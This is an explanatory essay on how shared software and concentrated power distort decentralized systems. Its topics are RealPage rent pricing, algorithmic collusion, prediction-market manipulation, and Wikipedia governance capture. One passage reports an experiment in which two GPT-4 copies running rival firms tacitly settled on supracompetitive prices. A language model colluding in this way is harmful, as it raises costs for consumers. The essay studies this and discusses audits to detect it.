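RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan is within 1% of it. According to the complaint in the Federal Register, the average acceptance rate for new leases by that definition was 40% to 50% between January 2017 and June 2023. The Justice Department preferred a looser test. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) cites an earlier press report that managers accepted 80% to 90% of recommendations.

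The 5% test is too loose to show much about whether managers follow the software. It allows a difference of $75 either way on a $1,500 apartment, so a manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent would often pass. The 1% test may be too strict, because a manager who adopts half of a large recommended increase would fail despite moving toward the recommended rent.

A simple example shows why partial compliance can be enough. Suppose two identical buildings compete for tenants, and each apartment costs its landlord $900 a month to provide. A building that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* can let this many apartments:

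q = 180 − 0.1p + 0.02r

| How the landlords set rents | Rent | Apartments let in each building | Monthly profit for each landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximizes their own profit | $1,500 | 60 | $36,000 |
| Both move halfway to the joint rent | $1,537.50 | 57 | $36,337.50 |
| They maximize their joint profit | $1,575 | 54 | $36,450 |

Landlords who move their rents halfway to the level that would maximize their joint profit get three-quarters of the extra profit. They could therefore be coordinating a good deal even if they accept 50% of the software's recommendations, though that rate doesn't prove any coordination.

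The example also shows why pressure to follow the recommended rent would matter. If one landlord charges $1,575, the other can earn about $36,900 by charging $1,508, which is more than either earns by cooperating. High joint rents are therefore unstable unless something discourages undercutting. A system could discourage it if it requires a written reason for every departure from the recommended rent and may report the departure to the manager's boss.

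### What happened to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim could not tell from public information whether RealPage's software maximized each landlord's profit separately or all its users' profits together, so they looked for evidence in rents. Their annual data on rents and occupancy ran from 2005 to 2019, by which time it covered some 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to identify which management companies had adopted pricing software, when, and which brand. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used such software, almost all of them either YieldStar or Lease Rent Options (LRO), a rival program that RealPage bought in December 2017.

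The first result is that during the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used the software had lower rents and fewer empty apartments than similar buildings that did not. During the recovery, from 2014 to 2016, they had higher rents and more empty apartments than similar buildings. This pattern is consistent with the software helping landlords respond faster to the market, whereas coordination would not explain the lower rents in the recession. RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies", which seems to have been true in the recession years.

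But better information and coordination both predict higher rents in a boom, so to tell them apart, Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods where different shares of buildings used the same program. If the software only helps landlords read the market, rents and occupancy among its users should rise or fall together as more buildings adopt it. If it coordinates them, rents should rise while occupancy falls, as in the example with two buildings. They found the second pattern for both YieldStar and LRO. The share of neighbouring buildings that used the *other* program made no significant difference.

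Limited vacancy could also keep rents high, because a building with only a few apartments left has little reason to cut its rents, even if it is competing hard. Average occupancy was 94.8% in the ten cities that the researchers studied most closely. But occupancy was lower where more buildings used the software, whereas it would have been higher if popular neighbourhoods simply had both more software and fewer vacancies. The remaining alternative is unmeasured costs. If something made apartments more expensive to run in exactly the places where a program was spreading, rents would rise and occupancy would fall without any coordination.

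To deal with costs, Calder-Wang and Kim built a model of renters' choices in the ten cities. They estimated that a typical building that raised its rent by 1% would lose about 3.3% of its tenants, but if every building in the data did so together, they would lose only about 1.3%. This is why landlords can gain from raising rents jointly. In the model, landlord *f* maximizes

own profit + τ × (the profits of other landlords using the same software)

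If τ is 0, landlords compete, and if it is 1, they act as one. Each value implies a markup for every building, and subtracting it from the rent gives an implied cost. If the assumed τ is right, these implied costs should be unrelated to things that affect competition but not costs, such as how closely a building resembles its neighbours. The researchers tested which value of τ came closer to meeting this condition.

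Before the 2017 acquisition that brought YieldStar and LRO under RealPage, a model of joint profit maximization fit the data better than a model of competition among YieldStar users and, separately, among LRO users. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For the two years after the acquisition, when RealPage seems to have run the programs separately, a test of full coordination across all their users was also inconclusive.

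Costs can't easily explain the split by brand, since an unmeasured cost would have to vary with the brand of software the neighbours used. But the split doesn't show that the algorithm was responsible. The complaint describes landlords sharing plans by telephone, by email and at RealPage's user meetings, which were separate for YieldStar and LRO. In one example from the Justice Department, a director at Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, gave a competitor Greystar's standard auto-accept settings when asked. Conversations among people who used the same program could have produced some of the pattern. Calder-Wang and Kim don't claim to have detected an act of coordination or shown that anyone broke the law.

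### Why the estimates of the cost differ

In their paper of 18 February 2026, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added an average of $25 a month to the markup on each apartment in 2019, and that about 4.2 million apartments used the software. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for 4.2 million apartments comes to only $1.26 billion. In slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference six days later, they put the monthly figure at $53. The number of apartments and the general method are the same, so the difference probably comes from different versions of the model. Because the estimate can vary this much, it is best read as an order of magnitude.

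President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers had estimated the cost of coordination at $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and $3.8 billion in total for 2023. Rents were higher by then, and the economists had only average rents and rates of software use for whole metropolitan areas, which hide differences between buildings. More importantly, they assumed coordination based on an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work and did not test for it, so their estimate is not independent evidence that it happened. They considered the estimate a lower bound, because landlords without the software can also charge more when their competitors do.

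Even $25 is under 2% of the average rent in the ten cities, $1,431. The shift in each decision is small, but the shifts all go in the same direction, and tenants cannot avoid them by switching to another landlord who uses the same program.

If one company had bought all these buildings, it could have raised rents in the same way, so centralizing ownership would have been no better for tenants, but it would have been easier to notice. The 50 largest management companies together run about 23% of American apartments in buildings with five or more units, and they would have had to submit a merger to antitrust regulators. After 2017, more than 95% of the landlords who used pricing software were customers of RealPage. The usual measures of ownership would not have shown that these landlords, who still made their own decisions, were getting advice from the same company.

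### What regulators thought had broken the landlords' independence

The Justice Department and RealPage agreed on a settlement on 24 November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina has since approved it, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported on 19 May. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty, and it told ProPublica that it had already made or planned the required changes. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms one by one, so it amounts to a list of the things that regulators believed had stopped landlords from deciding separately:

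- Rivals' secrets. RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' confidential data when it calculates a rent, apart from narrow exceptions.
- Fresh, local training data. It may train its models only on confidential data that are at least 12 months old and don't come from a current lease. Existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future ones may not distinguish areas within the country at all.
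- Borrowed histories. When a building has too little history of its own, the software borrows another building's. Competing buildings with different owners may no longer borrow the same one, because that would make their recommended rents converge.
- One-sided limits. If the software can exceed its maximum by some percentage, it must be able to go below its minimum by the same percentage, and the landlord chooses the figure.
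- Pressure to accept. RealPage may not require landlords to accept recommendations, reward them for it or obstruct a refusal. Each landlord must set their own limits for auto-accept.
- Conversation. RealPage may not survey landlords for confidential information or host discussions of pricing strategy at its user meetings.

A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend that period by up to 18 months. Officials may also inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

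Most of the settlement's terms deal with shared data, and some make it easier for landlords to refuse the software's advice. Competing landlords can still take advice from the same company and use a model trained on their pooled records from the year before last. If that model overestimates what tenants will pay, it will do so for all its users at once, as in any algorithmic monoculture. The settlement therefore leaves rent advice about as centralized as it was. It would be a sufficient remedy if the harm came from landlords sharing confidential data, but a weaker one if the harm came from their calculating rents in the same way.

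The government went somewhat further with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed in July, argues that landlords are more likely to compete when they cannot see each other's confidential data. Under the proposed terms, Willow Bridge may not pool data even among the owners whose buildings it manages, and it may not agree with a competitor to use a particular pricing product. The second rule comes closer to treating shared pricing software as a problem in itself, but competitors may still choose the same product separately.

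Not everyone accepts that the federal settlement is enough. A group that favours stronger enforcement objected to it, and the government replied that it fully resolves the problem (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). North Carolina told WSOC-TV that its own case was continuing. Renters have also won money from private lawsuits, and in November Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a Tennessee court had approved settlements worth nearly $360 million.

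Tenants had no say in the choice of software and could not see it working, but they and their governments could still sue. If the economists are right, the case shows that shared software can steer the decisions of separate landlords. The landlords could always turn the software off, but many had good reason to keep using it.

### Petrol stations with nothing to share

A ban on sharing data prevents coordination only if the coordination depends on shared data. Competitors may also learn to keep prices high by watching each other. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues, 2024) examines this possibility among German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely around 2017. The researchers had no list of adopters, so they looked for sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as more frequent adjustments.

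After adoption, prices rose in places with two competing stations but not in places with only one. If the software raised prices merely by estimating demand better, prices should have risen in both. Where there were two stations, margins increased only if both had adopted the software, and the increase took about a year to appear. That delay suggests that each program gradually learned that its competitor matched price cuts, which made cutting prices unprofitable.

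German petrol stations have to report their prices to a public database, so the programs did not need confidential data to do this. But the researchers could not see which company's software each station used. If both stations in a town had the same supplier, that might explain the result instead.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two simple learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, even though they did not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate. Each also learned to punish undercutting. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price. However, the programs needed a very large number of rounds to learn this,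 and the simulated market was much more stable than most real ones.

### When language models set the prices

Large language models don't need that long, because they have already learned a good deal about business in training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* by having two copies of GPT-4, then among the best models available, run competing firms for 300 rounds. In each round, each model received the past prices, its own sales and profits, and its earlier notes, then wrote new notes and chose a price. The instructions were to maximize its own firm's long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with the competitor.

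The models settled on prices well above the competitive level, and small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were. One version warned against doing anything that would undermine profitability, and another pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more. Prices were above the competitive level under both, but higher under the first. The notes that models wrote under the first version also contained more concern about starting a price war.

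This experiment combines two causes. Each copy of the model reacted to the other's prices, as the petrol stations may have done, but both firms also used the same model, with the same assumptions about the dangers of a price war. Running the two firms on models from different companies would help to separate these causes, though similar training might lead both models to the same cautious strategy. The experiment was also much simpler than a real market, with two sellers and no new competitors, and the models were far weaker than today's. More capable models may be better at finding profitable prices, whether or not anyone asks them to coordinate.

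The remedies for RealPage would do little here. A regulator cannot sensibly forbid a shop to look at its competitors' prices, and requiring each seller to use a different supplier would not stop the programs from learning about each other. Testing the program itself is more promising. Investigators could put it in a simulated market, have a competitor cut its price and see whether the program retaliates. Calder-Wang and Kim mention a proposal for authorities to audit or subpoena pricing algorithms, and suggest that a test like theirs could show when an investigation is worthwhile. With language models, investigators could also read the instructions and notes, though they might find only an innocent-sounding sentence such as "do not undermine profitability".

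### Shortcuts that everybody takes

Software can also bring people to the same place when none of them gains from being there together. Leonia is a small New Jersey town beside the approach to the George Washington Bridge. Foderaro reported in the New York Times in December 2017 that navigation apps were sending so many commuters through Leonia's narrow streets that the town decided to close 60 of them to outsiders during rush hours. Each driver had asked for the fastest route without coordinating with the others, and the apps had given many of them the same one.

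Suppose 1,000 drivers an hour want to cross a town. The main road always takes 20 minutes. A side road takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every 50 drivers who use it. Before navigation apps exist, only 100 local drivers know about the side road. They get through in 12 minutes, and the average for all 1,000 drivers is 19.2 minutes.

Now an app shows everybody the fastest route. Drivers switch to the side road as long as it saves them time, until 500 of them are using it and it takes 20 minutes too. Every driver now takes 20 minutes, so the average journey is slower than before, and the people who live on the side road have five times as much traffic. If the app's information were out of date and it sent all 1,000 drivers down the side road at once, their journey would take 30 minutes.

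The cause is shared data, combined with advice meant to benefit only the person who asked for it. Competition between apps would not help, because ten apps with the same traffic data would each recommend the side road until it was no faster. A central dispatcher could lower the average to 18.75 minutes by sending exactly 250 drivers down the side road, which would take them 15 minutes. But any of the other 750 could save five minutes by disobeying, so the dispatcher would have to hide the shortcut or forbid it.

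A toll on the side road worth five minutes of a driver's time would divide the traffic the same way and leave the choice with the drivers, but someone, presumably the town, would need the authority to set it. Drivers who fail to coordinate mostly delay one another, so better central coordination would solve their problem. It may have caused the tenants' problem, because landlords who coordinate gain at their tenants' expense.

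## Whether prediction markets resist manipulation

A prediction market might resist manipulation in a way that a majority vote cannot, because traders earn money by betting against people who are wrong. A mistake that many traders share should therefore give someone a reason to correct it. Landlords who share pricing software, by contrast, can earn more by moving their rents together.

A typical prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to profit by buying below 70 cents, so people often read the price as a probability. The two biggest exchanges are Kalshi, an American company, and Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain. Their combined monthly trading grew from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026 (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026, *Settlement Manipulation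 in Prediction Markets*).

### How a price combines beliefs

A vote counts people equally, but a price gives more weight to those who bet more. Suppose every trader gets the same satisfaction from doubling their money, however much they have. At a price of *p*, a trader with wealth *w* who believes the probability is π will then buy this many contracts:

w(π − p) / (p(1 − p))

A negative number means betting against the event. Every bet needs someone on the other side, so the numbers must add up to zero. They do when *p* is the average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth. If 99 people with $100 each believe the chance is 40%, and one person with $9,900 believes it is 60%, the price is 50 cents.

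Averaging traders' estimates limits the damage from a shared adviser. If a chatbot raises every trader's estimate by one percentage point, the price rises by one cent, whereas the same nudge decided the evenly split vote of 10,000 people 98% of the time. Removing that one-cent error requires a trader who disagrees with the chatbot and has money to bet.

### What it costs to push a price

Manifold, a site where users create their own markets, sets prices by formula, so the cost of manipulating them is easy to calculate. In the basic version, a program holds *y* Yes contracts and *n* No contracts, charges *n*/(*n* + *y*) for a Yes, and keeps *y* × *n* constant. Suppose it starts with 1,000 of each, so that a Yes costs 50 cents, and the true probability is 50%.

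A manipulator who wants the price at 80 cents pays in $1,000. The program turns this into 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No contracts, since a Yes and a No together are always worth $1, and gives the manipulator 1,500 Yes contracts. The program now holds 500 Yes and 2,000 No. The manipulator's contracts are worth $750 on average, so pushing the price costs $250 on average.

Anyone who knows the true probability can now buy 1,500 No contracts for $500, which brings the price back to 50 cents. These contracts are also worth $750 on average, so whoever buys them gains the $250 that the manipulator lost. Pushing the price again would cost the manipulator another $250.

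Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that manipulation can even make prices more accurate. In their model, traders suspect that somebody is manipulating the market but don't know in which direction. Because they can win money from the manipulator, more of them have reason to become well informed. But the argument assumes that traders can recognize a wrong price, and a large bet could come from somebody with real information instead of a manipulator.

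### Whether prices recover

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested whether manipulators could make prices less accurate in laboratory markets in 2006. Each trader had some information about an asset's value, and the researchers paid some traders extra to distort its price. The other traders expected biased offers and became choosier about which ones they accepted. Prices were as accurate as in markets without manipulators.

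In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (2008), Oprea, Porter and colleagues added outsiders who had to forecast an asset's value from its market price alone. Some traders tried to mislead them, but there was no evidence that the outsiders' forecasts got worse.

These markets were small and artificial, and most real traders don't know whether anybody is manipulating the price. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) therefore tested manipulation on 817 real markets on Manifold, with topics including elections, wars and AI. They randomly chose whether to raise each price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone. Each change used at most 200 units of the site's own currency, worth $2 as a donation to charity.

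The pushes opened a gap of ten points between the average prices of the two groups. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Recovery was faster in some kinds of market than in others:

| Markets | Share of the gap that closed in a week |
|---|---|
| All | 25% |
| Fewer traders than the median | 17% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% |
| Top quarter by number of traders | 37% |
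| Question not also on Metaculus | 23% |
| Question also on Metaculus | 47% |

The differences by number of traders and by presence on the forecasting site Metaculus fell just short of statistical significance, but both fit the researchers' explanation that traders learn from the price. In their simulations, about 40% of a push to the price disappeared when 11 traders ignored the price in forming their beliefs, and none of it disappeared when they trusted the price completely. Traders who all consult the same price share a source of advice, and Metaculus gave them a second one.

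When Manifold briefly introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices in 110 of these markets by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again recovered only partly over the six days for which they had complete data.

Thin markets are therefore cheap to move, and the effect can last for months. Busier markets recover better, but even the busiest groups in the main experiment, which were still small markets, had not recovered fully after a week. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a price change of the same size might last longer in a very large market, because it would cost more to reverse and the huge bet behind it would look more like inside knowledge.

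Large markets have a good record when nobody is known to be manipulating them. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi and Polymarket forecast the 2024 American presidential race more accurately than every poll-based model in its comparison. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts that year, which ran for only six days and attracted little money, were less accurate.

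### Who has the money

During that campaign, the Wall Street Journal reported that about $30 million of bets on Donald Trump had moved the price on Polymarket. A French trader turned out to have placed them. Some people suspected an attempt to make Trump look like the likely winner. The trader told the newspaper that the bets relied on private polls, and Trump won. At the time, other traders could not have known whether the bets reflected manipulation or good information, and so whether to bet against them.

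Most users trade too little to oppose a bet of that size. Pew Research Center found that the typical Polymarket user's average trade in May and June 2026 was worth $6.50. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026) examined 1.14 billion trades up to August 2026 and found that the most active 1% of wallets, the accounts that people trade from, did 79.2% of the trading by value. That figure measures how much they bought and sold, not how much they held.

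One per cent of 3.1 million wallets is about 31,000, so a few people do not control Polymarket as a whole, even if they sometimes control one of its markets. Concentration may also help accuracy. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) describes research finding that only about 3% of traders produce the accuracy credited to the crowd. The rest mostly supply the money those traders win. If so, whether a price resists manipulation depends on whether a small group is paying attention to that question.

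Trading volume is an unreliable guide to how much opposition a manipulator would face. Columbia University researchers estimated that a quarter of Polymarket's trading over three years came from users rapidly buying and selling the same contracts, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by 'Artificial' Activity, Study Finds* (2025).

### When bettors can change the outcome

Traders who push a prediction market's price away from the truth lose money only if they can't also change the outcome. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract on whether Bitcoin's price would be higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. Someone holding 100,000 Yes contracts bought at five cents each would gain $95,000 if Bitcoin finished higher, and could buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push its price up.

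Dai and colleagues found strong signs that people did this. After the launch, net buying or selling of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds before the contract closed. The jump was nearly four times as large when the bet was close to even. The price then partly reversed within ten seconds, which shouldn't have happened if the orders reflected real news.

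The researchers then examined the 10% of periods with the most unusual last-second trading. A side that the market gave at least a 90% chance normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when the late orders went against it. They identified 821 wallets, out of about 243,000, that made $8.2 million in those periods and roughly broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

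This doesn't prove what any individual intended, because the researchers picked out the wallets by their profits, and large late orders would overturn some bets even if the traders placing them had no contract. The wallets' profits after a rule change are more convincing evidence. In August, Polymarket began using Bitcoin's average price over the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. The researchers had used the same method to identify 921 wallets that made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change. Those wallets made $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

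The solution was a better rule, which one company had the power to adopt. More money in the contract would not have solved the problem, because it would have raised the reward for moving Bitcoin.

### Who decides what happened

Many contracts are about events that no price feed can settle. Polymarket sends most of these to UMA, a separate blockchain system. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit, and the proposal stands if nobody challenges it. If someone does, UMA token holders vote, and those who have committed more tokens get more votes.

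One Polymarket contract, with about $7 million in trading, was on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that no qualifying agreement existed in late March. Somebody still proposed resolving the contract as Yes, somebody else challenged the proposal, and the vote upheld it. *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, from Web3 Is Going Just Great, attributes the result to one large token holder. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome was not what its users had expected but refused to refund them.

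Traders who had judged the event correctly lost their money, and betting more would only have increased their losses. Controlling the vote that settles a market can be very profitable because contracts on the losing side sell for almost nothing once the outcome seems clear. Someone who bought a million of them at two cents each would pay $20,000 and collect $1 million if the vote wrongly went their way.

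Manipulating a vote takes few people. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes, and 13 controlled more than the 65% needed to pass a decision. Other voters also have an incentive to side with the expected majority. They usually vote for the truth because they expect others to, but they may follow a large holder who commits early to a wrong answer.

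Disputes are rare. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, under 1% of those that UMA settled, and Liu and colleagues found that over half the disputes in their data arose because somebody had proposed an outcome too early. Others come from unclear wording. In December 2025, token holders had to vote on whether opening Polymarket's American exchange to a few testers counted as launching it that year, a question on which traders had bet more than $59 million (Bloomberg, *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself*, 2025).

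Kalshi decides outcomes itself, so its traders must trust one company, though they know whom to sue. Liu and colleagues propose a compromise in which token holders vote first, and anyone who puts down a deposit can appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could confiscate the tokens of people who voted for a wrong answer, and the system would accept a dispute only if anyone controlling the vote would risk losing at least as much as they could gain by cheating. This keeps most decisions decentralized but gives the reviewer final authority.

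### Whether AI traders correct prices or move together

Software already does much of the trading. A Bloomberg analysis of Polymarket wallets, republished by The Edge Singapore in April 2026, found that a small number of accounts that "look to be automated bots" made most of the profits. The analysis doesn't show how much of the trading AI agents do, because such bots can follow simple rules without a language model. AI agents' share will probably grow. In September 2026 the investing app Public announced that its customers could have AI agents trade event contracts through Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*).

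The best evidence on how such agents behave together comes from simulations. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a quiz question was correct. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy's 70.2%, and a market of 40 did no better either. Mixing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.40, making ten models equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters.

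Much of the similarity came from training models to give answers people prefer. In the largest model tested, this training raised accuracy from 68% to 78% but also raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. The models were much weaker than today's, and the quiz was about common misconceptions, which may have made their errors more alike than they would be on ordinary forecasts.

The market did have one advantage over debate among the agents, which was its accuracy when nearly all of them were hostile. When Begin and colleagues told nine of the ten agents to work against the truth, the market was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 44.0% for debate. Debate did better when only one agent was hostile.

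Agents that think alike can also make prices more accurate. In the simulated financial market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices moved closer to an asset's true value as language models with accurate information about that value replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But in *Machine Spirits* (2026), where agents had to predict prices, some models produced bubbles because their agents settled on a similar mistaken strategy, much as people have in such experiments.

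A real market should eventually punish a shared mistake, and the wealth formula shows how quickly. Suppose AI agents have 80% of the money and believe that each of a series of events has a 70% chance. Everyone else correctly believes 50%. The price is 66 cents. Each time an event happens, the agents' wealth relative to the others' rises by a factor of 1.4 (0.7/0.5), and each time one doesn't, it falls by a factor of 0.6 (0.3/0.5). After 16 events, half of which happened, their advantage has shrunk from four to one to almost exactly one to one:

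4 × (1.4 × 0.6)⁸ ≈ 0.99

The price is now about 60 cents, still ten cents too high. Traders who keep getting things wrong lose money and therefore influence over the price, which doesn't happen in a vote. But this takes many settled questions, and it fails if the agents' owners keep adding money. The three models in Spiro's Metaculus study all overestimated how often events would happen, so agents built on them might well have made this kind of mistake.

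### Letting prices choose policies

Hanson has proposed a form of government called futarchy, in which elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and the government would adopt the policies that market forecasts show are likely to raise it. For each proposal, people would trade in two markets, one forecasting welfare if the government adopts the proposal and the other forecasting welfare if it does not. The government would adopt the proposal if the first forecast were higher. The exchange would then cancel and refund all bets in the market for the option not chosen.

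Suppose a mining company would gain $10 million from a permit. Contracts that pay $1 if welfare rises cost 48 cents in the market that assumes the permit is granted and 50 cents in the market that assumes it is not. The company could buy contracts in the first market until their price passed 50 cents. It would expect to lose money on them, but the loss might be far less than $10 million.

It could also bet against welfare in the market that assumes no permit until the price fell below 48 cents. If that worked, the government would grant the permit, and the exchange would refund the company's bets, so the manipulation would cost it nothing. Traders who had correctly bet the other way would also only get their money back. They could profit only by betting enough to stop the company, which weakens their incentive to correct the price. Using average prices, as Polymarket did with Bitcoin, would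 make a last-minute push harder but wouldn't change the refunds.

Keeping a person in charge of the decision can also lead to worse choices, because that person may trust market prices too little. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which managers could use market prices to choose policies. The managers relied on prices too little when manipulators were present, and mere suspicion of manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when there was none. Futarchy would avoid this excessive caution, but it would leave nobody to reject a suspicious price.

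### Which questions about AI a market could answer

The argument that prediction markets correct themselves is strongest when people can check the outcome, enough money is available to bet against a wrong price, and whoever settles the contract has no stake in it. Some questions about AI could meet these conditions, such as whether a particular model will pass a published test by June. Traders would soon know who was right, and similar questions would come up often enough for bad forecasters to lose their influence.

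Whether a company should let its AI run its own research is a harder question, because the harm might take years to appear and people might disagree about its cause. Distant payoffs are also a weak incentive. Someone who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would pay only about 39 cents for a contract certain to pay $1 in 24 years. And a person who correctly bet that humanity would lose control of AI might be unable to collect the winnings or use them.

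An exchange could offer contracts on something easier to settle, such as whether a panel of experts will judge in five years that the company's decision was safe. The price would then be a forecast of the panel's judgment, and anyone with enough money at stake would have a reason to influence its members.

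## Who holds power in Wikipedia's volunteer governance

Whoever holds enough tokens can decide the outcome of a disputed Polymarket contract. Wikipedia's volunteers instead settle questions of fact by editing one another's work and arguing about it in public, without tokens or prices. Wikipedia dates from 2001 and exists in more than 300 languages, and for much of its history software has advised volunteers on which changes to undo. It is therefore a good test of the premises that no single party can capture a decentralized system and that such a system is easier to correct when it goes wrong.

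### How volunteers settle a dispute

Almost anybody can change an article, and the change normally appears at once. Any other editor can revert the article to its earlier version. The two editors are then supposed to discuss the change on a page attached to the article until they and anyone else who joins in reach a consensus. For wider questions, editors open a "request for comment", a longer discussion of the same kind.

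Some volunteers have extra powers. Editors elect administrators, who can block accounts. Bureaucrats can appoint administrators, and checkusers can see the internet addresses behind accounts, which helps them catch one person posing as several. Wikipedia's banning policy lets the community ban an editor after a discussion. An arbitration committee can also ban editors, usually when somebody brings it a case. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that runs the servers, can ban anyone from all its projects.

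The process can be untidy. 404 Media's *Wikipedia cofounder Larry Sanger banned from site for canvassing* describes how editors agreed to ban one of the site's founders. Ban discussions should stay open for at least 72 hours, but an administrator banned Sanger early. Someone briefly lifted the ban, and it took effect again after the 72 hours had passed. Sanger called the discussion a "kangaroo court".

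| Layer | Who controls it on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Advice | Editors, the sources they cite, and software that flags suspicious edits |
| Choice | Whoever edits or reverts an article |
| Combination | The editors who take part in a discussion |
| Rules | Each edition's editors, within a few principles that all editions share |
| Stopping | Any editor can undo an edit; administrators, arbitrators and the Foundation can stop a person; the Foundation can switch off the site |

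Choice among Wikipedia's volunteers is about as decentralized as it could be, but they depend on a much smaller group, the administrators, to stop someone. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) report in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* that English Wikipedia had 411 active administrators, a record low, and that the Serbian edition had 11 for more than 713,000 articles.

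### Whether power concentrates as a wiki grows

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in the early twentieth century that large organizations tend to become oligarchies, however democratic their ideals. In his account, a few early leaders take over the positions of authority and then begin to serve their own interests. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested this on 683 large wikis, which are websites that their users write together. The for-profit company Wikia hosted all of them, and none was an edition of Wikipedia. The researchers had the full record of edits from 2004 to April 2010.

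As a wiki gained contributors, it became less likely to add administrators. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of contributors (about 2.7 times as many people, if the logarithm is natural) multiplied the odds of a new appointment by 0.81. Existing administrators did more of the administrative work. They also reverted more edits by experienced contributors, even after the researchers adjusted for how much those contributors edited. Shaw and Hill estimate that a 1% increase in accounts was associated with a 5% increase in these reverts. Taken literally, that means doubling the accounts would multiply the reverts about 30 times, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

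These results are evidence of entrenchment, but not necessarily of abuse. An administrator who reverts an experienced editor may be guarding a privilege or fixing a mistake, and the data don't show which. The results are also averages, and some of the wikis stayed much more democratic than others.

Control of the rules can also narrow to fewer people. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that editors of English Wikipedia proposed 348 policies in 2006 and adopted 24. In 2011 they proposed 16. Over the years, editors became more likely to revert changes to existing policies, especially changes made by newer editors. Someone who joined in 2011 could still edit almost any article, but had less say in the rules than someone who had joined in 2004.

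### Ten years of capture in Croatia

From 2011 or earlier until 2020, a small group of administrators abused their position to fill Croatian Wikipedia with far-right bias and disinformation. To learn how, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill interviewed 15 people, most of them editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions, for *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023). One example of the bias was the article on Jasenovac, an extermination camp run by Croatia's fascist regime during the Second World War. From 2017 to 2020, the article called Jasenovac a "collection and labor camp" and gave the death tolls proposed by deniers the same weight as those of historians.

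The group took over by controlling appointments. The founding editors had gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and for a time one of their successors was practically the only active bureaucrat. Another leader coordinated with allies in private chats and installed friendly administrators and two checkusers. The checkusers' job included catching fake accounts, which the group was using to rig elections. The edition had no written procedure for removing an administrator, and editors who complained about the bias risked being blocked.

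In principle, anybody could still edit Croatian Wikipedia during those years, but the group could stop edits, and that was enough to control what the articles said.

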